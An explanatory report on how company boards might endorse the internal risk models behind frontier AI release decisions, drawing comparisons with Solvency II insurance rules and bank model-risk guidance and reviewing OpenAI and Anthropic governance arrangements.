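# Board endorsement of the internal risk models behind AI release decisions

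## What a board is asked to endorse before an AI release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a few companies build them. Before releasing one, a company tries to estimate how much serious harm the release could lead to, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon or a criminal gang break into more corporate networks. Staff imagine how an attack would unfold, test what the model can do, decide what level of ability is cause for alarm, and judge how well the company's safeguards will hold up. They then recommend releasing the model, releasing it with safeguards, or holding it back. A board endorses this method of estimating risk when the directors, or a committee of them, put on record that the company may rely on it for a stated use.

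The word "model" has two meanings here. The *AI model* is the system the company may release. The *risk model* is the company's internal method for estimating how dangerous the AI model is from test results and assumptions. If the company uses a useless risk model to assess a fairly harmless AI model, nobody will find out, because nothing goes wrong. The harm may come a year later, when the company uses the same risk model to assess a dangerous AI model.

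Banks have faced this problem for longer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, uses "model risk" for the financial damage that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a model's output. Under this definition, even a sound model carries high model risk if someone uses it for the wrong purpose. This is why an endorsement includes a "stated use". A risk model built for an AI model offered to customers through a monitored online service does not support a decision to publish the same AI model for anyone to download and alter. The parallel with banks is imperfect because much of the harm from a mistaken AI risk model would fall on people with no stake in the company.

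### From a threat scenario to a decision

A risk model starts with a *threat scenario*, an account of who might do what to whom. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build theirs from an actor, a target and a means of attack. The published lists they drew on would yield 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone, so they keep a handful based on historical precedent and plausibility. Their later calculations don't account for the scenarios they drop. Somebody also has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count, and a single company can use two different thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, so it would include a scenario that kills 200 people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which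 remains in use beside it, would exclude that scenario because it reserves "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The next step is the *capability test*, which measures whether the AI model can do what the scenario requires. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a simulated corporate network that an attacker must work through in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, these success rates are uncertain, and Anterola and colleagues put the exact statistical interval around a result of 2 in 10 at roughly 3% to 56%. Someone must also estimate what success in a simulation implies about success against a real company. Murray and colleagues do this by asking experts to suppose that a particular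 task is the hardest the AI model can solve, and then to estimate how likely a criminal group using the model would be to get through a given stage of the attack. The experts' answers, with their own ranges of uncertainty, become the probabilities in the risk model, so even the part that looks most like measurement depends partly on judgement.

*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to draw out an AI model's best performance. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to elicit its abilities. On the simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails all ten attempts with one token budget may therefore succeed with a larger one, and an attacker can use more tokens than the testers did. OpenAI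 accordingly treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found a commitment to full elicitation in seven of twelve published policies.

A *threshold* is the level of capability or risk that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, most of them stated in words rather than numbers. For example, an AI model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, and someone has to judge what counts as meaningful. Where a company sets its thresholds can matter more than its test results. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards,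 while Mythos Preview, which did three times as well on the simulated network, crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic's policy had none. Murray and colleagues object that such thresholds measure what an AI model can do, which is only the source of the risk, and leave out how many people would try to misuse it and how much damage each success would cause.

The developer then has to say how much its safeguards reduce the risk. These usually include training the AI model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, checking identities and banning accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to quantify the reduction. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) The developer pays a "red team" to get forbidden answers out of the safeguarded AI model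 and records how many hours each answer takes. It adds those hours to the time a would-be attacker needs, and then estimates how many attackers would give up before succeeding. The developer measures the hours, but its estimate of how many attackers would give up relies on an expert's guess, made without interviewing any attackers.

The number also has to stay accurate over time. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the AI model to answer anything, the safeguards give almost no protection. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the threshold three months after such a discovery, so they argued that a developer who could respond within one month would be quick enough. The three months came from example settings, and they concede that a month would be too slow for harms an attacker can cause in days.

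Last, the *decision rule* turns all this into "release", "release with safeguards" or "hold". In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the rule is numerical and allows deployment only if the estimated risk is below a fixed level. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy an AI model whose residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels, but whether an AI model has reached a threshold is ultimately a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. A board that endorses such a rule is largely endorsing the judgment of the people who apply it.

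### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 people or groups a year make a serious attempt at some catastrophic attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI. The company's tests suggest that its new AI model would double that chance. Its red team suggests that the safeguards stop 90% of the help. The expected number of extra successes a year is then

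attempts × baseline success rate × proportional increase from AI × share of the help that gets past the safeguards

which is 20 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002. (The third number is 1 because doubling adds 100% to the baseline.) Now let a sceptical colleague redo the sum. She thinks that better elicitation would have shown a fivefold increase, which adds four times the baseline, and that the safeguards will stop only half of the help.

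| Assumption | Company's estimate | Sceptic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20 | 20 |
| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with AI and no safeguards | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of the help that safeguards stop | 90% | 50% |
| Expected extra successes a year | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The sceptic's estimate is twenty times higher than the company's, at one extra catastrophe every 25 years on average rather than one every 500. If the company's rule is to hold anything above 0.01 a year, the company would release the AI model with safeguards and the sceptic would hold it. Without the safeguards, the company's own figures give 0.02 a year, twice the permitted level, so its case for release depends on the 90% reduction it attributes to them.

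Both columns assume that the number of attempts stays at 20. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of "uplift", or added danger from AI: attackers may succeed more often, launch more attacks, or go after larger and better-defended victims. The sum above covers only the success rate. If the AI model also led another 20 people a year to try, and the company's other figures stayed the same, 40 attempts at a success rate of 0.11% would give 0.044 successes. Without the AI model there would have been 0.02, so the extra is 0.024, which is twelve times the company's estimate and well over the line. If the AI model put bigger targets within reach, the result would not change, because the sum counts successes regardless of their size.

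The uplift model that Clymer and colleagues propose is more refined than this but has the same basic structure. They list its assumptions, including that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that attempts don't influence one another. They write that some of these assumptions are false, but that a developer can choose conservative versions of all of them. They also call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but maintain that an uncertain model is generally better than none.

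The multiplication itself hardly needs a board. (The Federal Reserve's definition of a model leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic altogether.) What the directors in the example would be endorsing is a set of assumptions:

- the scenario covers the attacks that matter;
- about 20 serious attempts a year take place, and releasing the AI model will not bring more;
- one attempt in a thousand succeeds unaided;
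- the testers drew out everything the AI model has to offer an attacker;
- the safeguards stop nine-tenths of it, and will go on doing so after release;
- 0.01 extra catastrophes a year is a risk the company may impose on other people.

Historical records bear on the baseline, and tests bear on the uplift and the safeguards. The last item is a question of values that no test can settle, and the company's engineers have no more authority on it than its directors do.

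Few real risk models are this tidy. In a full calculation for cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues estimated that unrestricted public access to an AI model at the level of Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. To bring that under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would give them. They found no sourced figures for how well safeguards such as customer vetting work, so they used their own. They therefore make firm claims only about open public access and treat their verdict on vetted access as sensitive to the inputs. For biological attacks, they judged the evidence too thin to support any number. A developer without numbers still has to decide whether to release, and its decision still depends on beliefs about attempts, uplift and safeguards, but those beliefs are harder for a director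 to find because they are in prose or unwritten.

### Three different signatures

A board can approve a safety framework, a risk model or a single release, and its members can approve any one of these while believing they have also dealt with the others.

The *safety framework* is the developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a threshold is crossed. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. In the worked example, the framework would contain the promise to hold back any AI model that adds more than 0.01 catastrophes a year. The 20 attempts and the 90% belong to the *risk model*, and the framework would not normally include them. The risk model may be scattered across threat assessments, test protocols and reports on safeguards. Outsiders often cannot inspect it because, as Anterola and colleagues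 note, companies tend to rely on proprietary tests. A board that approves a *release* accepts one result, the 0.002, for one AI model offered in one way.

So a board that approves only the framework leaves the 90% figure to the staff, while one that approves only the release accepts that figure, perhaps without having seen it. The framework, the risk model and the release decision also go out of date at different rates. OpenAI has committed to assessing its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once every 12 months. For each AI model, it has also committed to a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A risk model falls between the two, since it outlasts any single release but a new jailbreaking method can invalidate one of its inputs overnight.

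### The people involved

The *board of directors* is the body with ultimate responsibility for the company, and it can usually appoint and dismiss the chief executive. It may hand the detailed work to a *safety committee*, a smaller group of directors charged with safety and security. Companies also have safety committees made up of employees, which is confusing, because these belong to management and a decision by one of them is not a decision by the board. *Executives* run the company and answer to the board. The teams that build the AI model and the risk model generally report to them, and so do the people who want the product to ship on time. (At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders approves the threat models, executives decide on deployment and a board committee oversees them.)

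*Validators* check whether a risk model is fit for its stated use, and they should not be the people who built it. The Federal Reserve asks banks for "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Standing is the easiest of these to forget, but a reviewer whose memos go unanswered has not provided effective challenge. Validators of AI risk models also do not yet have an agreed standard for showing that such a model is right.

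*Internal auditors* are also supposed to be independent, but their job differs from validation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board on whether the company's governance, risk management and controls work. Under the banking guidance, auditors check that the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and that staff follow them; they generally do not repeat the validation. In the worked example, a validator would check whether the safeguards stop 90% of the help, and an auditor would check whether anyone independent had tested this and how management responded to the result. Gomez and colleagues would have auditors at AI developers examine dangerous-capability tests as well, which brings the two jobs closer together. They also cite the European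 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing their risk processes and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but does not specify who does the assessing.

### Where opinions divide

There are four main positions on the board's role. The first is that directors should approve the risk model itself, as insurers' boards approve the internal models that help to set their capital. The second is that executives should approve it, since they have the technical staff, and the board should oversee how they do so. The third is that outside experts must validate the risk model before the board signs anything, because neither directors nor executives should be trusted with the question alone. The fourth, and most sceptical, is that a board should endorse only a limited argument about a particular use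 of a particular AI model, and should withhold its endorsement if even that argument is unsound.

Much of the disagreement concerns three questions. Can anyone validate these risk models when the catastrophes they cover have mostly never happened? Can directors judge a risk model for themselves, or will they only repeat what management tells them? How long does an endorsement remain valid while the AI model, its safeguards and its attackers keep changing?

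## The view that boards should approve the risk model itself, as insurers' boards do

European insurance law already puts this view into practice. Under Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' capital, an insurer must keep enough capital of its own to pay claims in a very bad year. It can calculate the amount with a standard formula, or ask its supervisor (the public authority that oversees insurers) for permission to use an *internal model* that its own staff have built. The internal model may fit the business better than the formula does, but it may also produce a conveniently low figure, which frees capital for other purposes. AI developers face a similar temptation, because a low enough estimate of danger lets them release the product.

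### What an insurer's directors sign

Article 116 of Solvency II requires an insurer's board to approve the application to use an internal model and any later application to make a major change to it. Article 120, the *Use test*, makes the board responsible for ensuring that the model's design and operation stay appropriate and that the model continues to reflect the insurer's risks.

Strictly, then, the directors approve an application and the supervisor approves the model, so no insurer's board has the last word on its own model. The two are still close, because a board can hardly ask a supervisor to accept a model that it would not rely on itself, and under Article 120 its members cannot claim that the model was the actuaries' responsibility.

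The directors also have to understand what they are signing. Under Article 225 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), which supplies much of the detail of Solvency II, they must be able to show the supervisor on request that they know:

- the model's structure, and how it fits the business and the rest of risk management;
- its scope and purposes, including the risks it leaves out;
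- the general method of calculation;
- its limitations;
- the diversification effects it takes into account.

Most of this applies directly to an AI risk model, but the last item, diversification, needs some adapting. An insurer relies on diversification when it holds less capital than the sum of its separate risks would require, because it expects that a hurricane and a stock-market crash will rarely happen together. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it expects that an attacker who gets past one safeguard will probably be stopped by the next. If a single jailbreaking method defeats both the AI model's training to refuse and the filter on its outputs, the second safeguard adds much less protection than the developer calculated. Insurers have to justify their diversification assumptions with empirical evidence and allow for diversification failing in extreme conditions. A director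 of an AI developer could reasonably ask whether anyone has tested if the safeguards fail together.

The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission's *GFSC Guidance Note Solvency 2* (2025), written for insurers under Gibraltar's own Solvency II regime, sets out how well directors should understand their company's model. They need not be experts in modelling, but they should be able to explain the model's main strengths, limitations and judgements, the assumptions that affect the result most, and whose advice they relied on. The regulator may interview non-executive directors (those who don't also run the company), singly or together, to find out whether they can. Directors who feel unable to meet these expectations should demand the time and support they need.

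By this standard, a director of the AI company in the worked example would have to know that the case for release depends on the safeguards stopping 90% of the help, and who besides the safeguards team had checked that figure. She would not have to know how to run a capability test. A person without a biology degree could meet this standard, though real directors may not.

### The standards behind the signature

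Articles 121 to 125 of Solvency II set standards that an internal model must meet, so a board's approval cannot make a poor model acceptable. The first group of standards covers statistical quality, and under the 2015 delegated regulation an insurer must justify each assumption, explain why it did not use the relevant alternatives, and identify the circumstances in which the assumption would be considered false. AI developers could adopt this last requirement now. The company in the worked example might write that its 90% figure is false if a red team finds a universal jailbreak, or if attackers succeed in a language that the testers never tried. A director can check whether these conditions are stated without having to judge the figure's accuracy.

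The less well-known rules on "future management actions" fit AI safeguards surprisingly well. An insurer's model may assume that managers will respond sensibly to a crisis, for example by cutting discretionary payments, and this assumption lowers the capital requirement. The insurer must therefore compare the assumed actions with what managers did in the past. Its board must also approve a plan that covers the circumstances in which managers might be unable to act. AI risk models contain similar assumptions. Clymer and colleagues, for example, assumed that a developer would respond to a universal jailbreak within a month. Under the insurers' rule, a developer whose last such response took ten weeks would have to explain why it expects the next one to take four weeks.

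The calibration requirement sets the level of protection that an insurer's model must be built to meet. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission defines that level as the value at risk of the insurer's own funds "at the 99.5% confidence level over one year", meaning that losses should exceed the capital requirement in no more than one year in 200. An insurer may use a different measure or time period if it can show that policyholders get equivalent protection, but it doesn't choose the level of protection. The AI developer in the worked example chose its own limit of 0.01 extra catastrophes a year.

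An insurer must have its model validated by people who are free from the influence of those who built and run it. To check this, it must consider the reporting lines of internal validators, and how it pays external ones and what other work it gives them. At least once a year, it tests the model's results and key assumptions against experience, as far as data are available. It also breaks down its actual profits and losses by type of risk to see whether the losses came from the sources the model predicted. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be to check whether the misuse it detects resembles the scenarios it modelled. Experience is a much poorer guide to disasters that have rarely or never happened.

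Finally, the insurer must document the model well enough for a knowledgeable outsider to understand the design and form a sound judgement on it. It must also be possible to reproduce the model's outputs from the documents and the inputs, and the insurer must record the circumstances in which the model does not work effectively. An AI developer would fail this requirement, whatever its model's results, if part of the model was known only to a few employees and not written down.

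### The use test

An insurer could meet all these standards without using its internal model to run the business, so it must also pass the use test, which requires it to show that the model is widely used and plays an important role in its governance. Under Article 226 of the 2015 delegated regulation, the model has to support decisions, including the choice of business strategy, and the board has to discuss the model and its results regularly. The insurer must also use the model to assess potential decisions with material effects before taking them, and should act on the results where relevant. If it leaves the model out of some part of its governance, it has to explain why.

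People who rely on a model have reason to notice its faults. The Federal Reserve says that business managers at banks whose work depends on a model's results may question its methods, particularly when the results are unexpected. A model that exists only for a regulator has no such users. For AI developers, the test would help distinguish a risk model that shapes a release from one that staff put together afterwards to justify the release.

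A weakness of the use test is that managers may complain only when the model overstates risk. A product manager has a strong reason to challenge an estimate that blocks a launch but little reason to question one that permits it. A model that understates risk could therefore pass the test easily. Passing shows that the company takes its risk model seriously, but validators still have to check whether the model is sound enough to rely on.

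*Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which revises Solvency II, leaves Articles 116 and 120 unchanged. It amends only two of the articles on internal models, one on reporting to supervisors and one on a technical adjustment for credit spreads. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026), which makes the accompanying changes to the delegated regulation, keeps the rules on directors' understanding and the use test as they were. EU Monitor (2025), which tracks EU legislation, gives 30 January 2027 as the date from which the directive's changes apply, and Ashurst, a law firm, expects the changes to the delegated regulation to take effect on the same day.

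One addition that is relevant to AI, however, will require insurers to have internal procedures to avoid relying too heavily on past data where climate change is shifting the trend. The Commission explains that past events may not capture such trends, so a model built on them may understate the risk. The baseline in the worked example, one success in a thousand unaided attempts, may also understate the risk if attackers are getting better tools every few months.

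### What banking rules ask of boards

Banking regulators disagree about what to submit to directors. EU law is close to the insurance rule. Under *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank may use its own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital it needs. The June 2019 version of Article 189 requires both senior management and the board, or a designated board committee, to approve "all material aspects of the rating and estimation processes". They must all have a general understanding of the rating systems and a detailed understanding of the reports the systems produce. Senior managers must also have a good understanding of how the systems are designed and operate, and must tell the board or its committee about material changes and exceptions.

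This version may suit AI developers better than the insurers' because it explicitly allows a committee to give approval on the board's behalf. A safety committee of three or four directors could spend a day on a risk model, while a full board probably would not because its agenda also includes the accounts and the chief executive's pay.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks. Its *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for managing model risk. According to the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, the PRA expects directors to set the bank's appetite for model risk, appoint someone to be accountable for the framework and approve the bank's policy for managing that risk. The principles don't show that British regulators think approving a policy is enough, because the PRA meant them to complement its existing requirements, and *PS6/23*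 (2023) limits them to banks that already have permission to calculate their capital with internal models.

American guidance is the least demanding. The guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7 (2011) gives bank directors no role. It recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models and generally validate each one before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to restrict or monitor its use. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, so it does not cover a developer's use of one AI model to grade another's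 test answers. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on such systems.

A plausible reason for the split is that a large bank uses too many models, for everything from card fraud to mortgage pricing, for its directors to examine each one, so they approve a policy instead. But where an institution's capital depends on a particular model, European lawmakers have wanted the board to approve the model itself. An AI developer looks more like the second case. It may have only a handful of risk models, perhaps one for biological attacks and another for cyberattacks, and the release of its main product can depend on any of them.

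### The misuse example under the insurers' procedure

The insurance and banking rules were not written for AI developers, so applying them to a release decision is an inference. The details below are invented and concern the company from the worked example, which estimated that its new AI model would lead to 0.002 extra catastrophes a year, below its own limit of 0.01.

The company begins with an inventory of its risk models. The entry for this one lists its version number, its component documents and its owner, the executive accountable for it. The entry also states the risk model's use, which is to assess misuse of AI models that customers access through the company's monitored online service.

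The owner then writes down every assumption, with the evidence for it, the alternatives she rejected and the circumstances that would prove it false. This may be the most valuable part of the exercise, and it happens before any director is involved. She finds that the figure of 20 serious attempts a year comes from a consultant's report, and that nobody has written down any reason to believe the release won't increase it.

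Next, a validator who reports to neither the owner nor the product team tests what he can. He reruns the capability tests with a larger budget and hires a red team that works in several languages.

| Assumption | Owner's figure | Validator's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 20, with no increase after release | 20 is plausible; no evidence on whether release brings more |
| Success rate without AI | 0.1% | 0.1%, based on very few cases |
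| Success rate with AI and no safeguards | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Share of the help that safeguards stop | 90% | 80% |
| Expected extra successes a year | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The estimate has quadrupled but is still below 0.01, and a board in a hurry would approve the risk model at this point. The validator's report should make hasty approval harder. The Gibraltar Financial Services Commission warns insurers that if such a report is mainly a detailed, bottom-up justification of the model, directors may be unable to challenge the assumptions that matter. The regulator wants validators to concentrate on those assumptions and summarise their conclusions for the board. It also expects directors to draw on sources other than the model's developers.

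One non-executive director asks how many more people would have to attempt an attack before the estimate exceeded the limit. The validator estimates that each attempt succeeds 0.14% of the time when the AI model is available with its safeguards. Twenty-two attempts would then produce 0.0308 successes a year, which is 0.0108 more than the 0.02 expected in a world without the AI model. Two extra attempts a year would take the increase over the limit, or eight on the owner's more optimistic figures. Nobody has tested the assumed number of attempts, and a small error in it could make the estimate exceed the limit. Insurers have to carry out a more elaborate version of this exercise, called a *reverse stress test*, in which they start from the company's failure and work back to the most probable events that could cause it.

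Another director asks what happens if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The validator's figures give 0.04 extra successes a year without safeguards. If attempts are spread evenly, one month without working safeguards raises the annual estimate from 0.008 to about 0.0107, which is over the limit. Two weeks raises it to about 0.0092. The owner says her team would need two weeks to fix the problem, but the director asks about the last time and learns that it took six.

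The board could refuse to approve the risk model. It could also approve it with conditions, which the secretary records in the minutes:

- The approval covers the monitored online service and nothing else.
- Only customers whom the company has vetted may use the AI model's advanced biology functions. The owner may not lower her estimate on this account until she has measured how well vetting works.
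- If a universal jailbreak remains open for two weeks, staff switch those functions off.
- The owner reports every quarter on any sign that the release is attracting new attackers.

The fourth condition is the weakest, because the company can observe only the people who use its own service, and a careful attacker will look like a student. The third relies on staff carrying out the order when customers are complaining. The board's approval solves neither problem, but the directors now know which two facts could overturn their decision. Gibraltar's regulator expects boards to track the problems validators find until they are resolved, so the directors in this example would keep the missing evidence on new attackers on their agenda after the launch.

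The use test comes half a year after the release, when an internal auditor looks for evidence that the company relies on the risk model. Good evidence would be a launch that the company delayed because the estimate was too high, or money that it moved to the safeguards team after the validator's report. Minutes that only record directors thanking the model's owner for a presentation don't count. The auditor can also check dates, because a calculation that the company ran after announcing the launch cannot have influenced the decision.

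The auditor may find few decisions to examine, since a developer may release only a few major AI models a year, while an insurer makes decisions about prices and capital all the time. The company could use the risk model more often by applying it to smaller decisions, such as whether to raise a customer's usage limit or give the AI model access to a new tool. Those decisions can also increase danger, even if no one calls them releases.

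### Without a supervisor or a capital buffer

The main objection is that an insurer's board approves the model as one part of a larger system, and an AI developer would adopt board approval without the rest. An insurer's supervisor makes the final decision. According to the Gibraltar Financial Services Commission, the supervisor can require extra capital to cover a model's known limitations, or restrict how the insurer uses the model. It also makes its own quantitative checks, although it doesn't pass or fail a model on any single figure. Under the 2025 directive, insurers with approved internal models will have to send their supervisors a standard-formula estimate every two years for comparison with the model's. Regulators and directors have no standard formula for AI-assisted catastrophes that could show them that a company's estimate was suspiciously low.

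Insurers must also hold enough capital to absorb significant unforeseen losses over a year and still pay their policyholders. If an internal model is somewhat too optimistic, that capital absorbs the losses first. An AI developer's risk model produces a decision to release or hold, with no similar reserve to absorb the losses if the model is wrong. A company could set aside a fund to compensate businesses for cyberattacks, but no fund could undo the harm to victims of a biological attack.

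A supporter of board approval might reply that the board matters more when there is no supervisor, because without its review the only people who have judged the risk model may be executives who want to release the product. This is a good reason for directors to examine the model, but it does not show that they would examine it carefully. An insurer's director knows that an official may ask her to explain the model, whereas a director of an AI developer would face such an interview only if someone arranged it. The developer could appoint outsiders to question its directors and publish what they found. These outsiders would have some of a supervisor's ability to embarrass directors, but they could not refuse to approve the model.

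The board could also try to replace the capital buffer with a margin of safety, by accepting only estimates well below the limit. In the original worked example, the sceptic's estimate was twenty times the company's. To guard against an error of that size, the board would have to reject any estimate above 0.0005 a year, including the company's own first estimate of 0.002. A margin large enough to cover the real uncertainty may therefore rule out most releases, while a smaller one would protect only against smaller errors. Insurers largely avoid this problem because they can hold more capital and keep selling policies.

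Insurers also have a fallback if their internal model is rejected. Gibraltar's regulator tells them to have an alternative method ready in case it rejects the model, and to know what they would do in that event. An AI developer can do the same without a supervisor or a reserve fund. Before the board meets, executives can write down what they will do if the directors reject the risk model, such as keeping the AI model in internal testing or offering it without its most dangerous functions. If executives have no such plan and have already announced an imminent launch, few boards will withhold approval.

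## The view that executives should approve the risk model and the board should oversee them

Most of the leading AI developers leave the risk model to their executives. Staff build it, senior managers approve it and decide on each release, and the directors oversee this process and step in if they see a reason to. Under this arrangement, directors are responsible for putting competent people in charge of the method and for noticing when those people go wrong, whereas an insurer's directors are responsible for the method of calculation itself.

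Executives normally run a company while its board oversees them. The directors of a construction firm, for example, don't usually approve the load calculations for each bridge. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires a corporation's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" let directors leave the running of the company to its officers.

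### The case for leaving it to executives

One reason for this view is that executives can act faster than a board. In the earlier misuse example, a month without working safeguards was enough to push the company over its own limit. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the assumption that safeguards stop 90% of the model's help with misuse could be false within a day, and staff would have to act on a new estimate before the directors could meet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's internal advisers to handle a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, and their chair coordinates with the company's leaders on any immediate response.

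Speed matters much less when a change would make the next release easier to justify. An executive who wants to raise the 90% figure to 95% can usually wait two weeks for the board. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to let executives tighten safeguards on their own authority, but it has little bearing on who should approve a risk model before a planned launch.

A stronger reason for leaving approval to executives is expertise. Years of running tests help a person judge whether testers drew out everything an AI model can do, and the people with that experience work for the executives. Most outside directors have other jobs. If they approved a testing protocol, they would largely be relying on the word of the head of testing, and supporters of this view would rather the record showed that reliance openly.

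The best reason to leave approval to executives is probably that it keeps managing separate from supervising. Suppose directors approve a risk model and later learn that it was badly wrong. They would have to investigate their own decision, and they would have an incentive to find that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. If the chief executive had approved the model instead, they could ask her why she relied on a consultant's guess, and replace her if they disliked the answer. She would also be clearly responsible, whereas a board and a management team that had both approved the model could blame each other. But this argument assumes that the directors learn enough about the model to know that it relied on a guess.

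### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, staff test each new frontier model before release and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If an AI model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for more evidence, recommend deployment or recommend further safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

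The Safety Advisory Group also reviews and approves the threat models from which OpenAI derives its thresholds. This is the closest the framework comes to endorsement of a risk model, and the group is part of management. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and, for one-year terms, its members. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation; under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". The group may be highly expert, but its members depend for reappointment on the leaders of the organisation whose work they are judging, which makes it harder for them to provide effective challenge.

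The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from management, and the full board may reverse a decision. As with releases, the group recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides on them. For the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI presents material updates to the committee "for oversight". Neither framework requires directors to approve it, or the risk models behind it, before the company uses them.

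OpenAI accepted stronger terms in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a kind of company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit kept control. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on terms set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Four of its paragraphs bear on release decisions:

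- **Paragraph 8.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave the financial interests of stockholders out of account.
- **Paragraph 9.** The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
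- **Paragraph 10.** The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they receive about safety.
- **Paragraph 11.** The committee can require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it.

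The last of these powers allows the committee to disagree with the risk model. In the original worked example, the company's method permitted the release, but a committee with OpenAI's powers could still refuse. It could refuse because it disbelieved the 90% figure, without having to show that the AI model had crossed a threshold. Paragraph 11 does not give the committee the power to allow a release that the thresholds forbid.

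The "effective approval right" is harder to interpret. It could mean that every release needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee can stop a release. The difference matters when the committee has not considered a release, which could then go ahead only under the second reading. The word "approval" suggests the first reading, but the memorandum also describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring. Under the framework then in force, the chief executive decided and the committee could review his decision. The contract should settle the question. OpenAI must give it to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require the company to publish it.

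Whether the right covers the risk model is also a matter of interpretation. The memorandum defines the committee's remit in terms of OpenAI's safety "processes and practices" for developing and deploying models, and a risk model is plausibly one of those processes. The committee may well be entitled to approve the risk model, but the memorandum does not require it to.

Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the committee as "a critical decision maker" on safety, a larger role than the *Preparedness Framework* suggests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses the milder language of oversight. The roles may change again, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI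 To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The nonprofit and the company are also less separate than their legal structure implies, because many of the same people sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." To counter this, the memorandum provides for annual training on directors' duties to each board and for at least one director, besides the committee's chair, who serves only the nonprofit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

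### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy is built around Risk Reports, which Anthropic introduced in version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, these reports cover threat models, test results and safeguards, and explain why the company decided to go ahead. A Risk Report is therefore close to a written risk model that includes its result.

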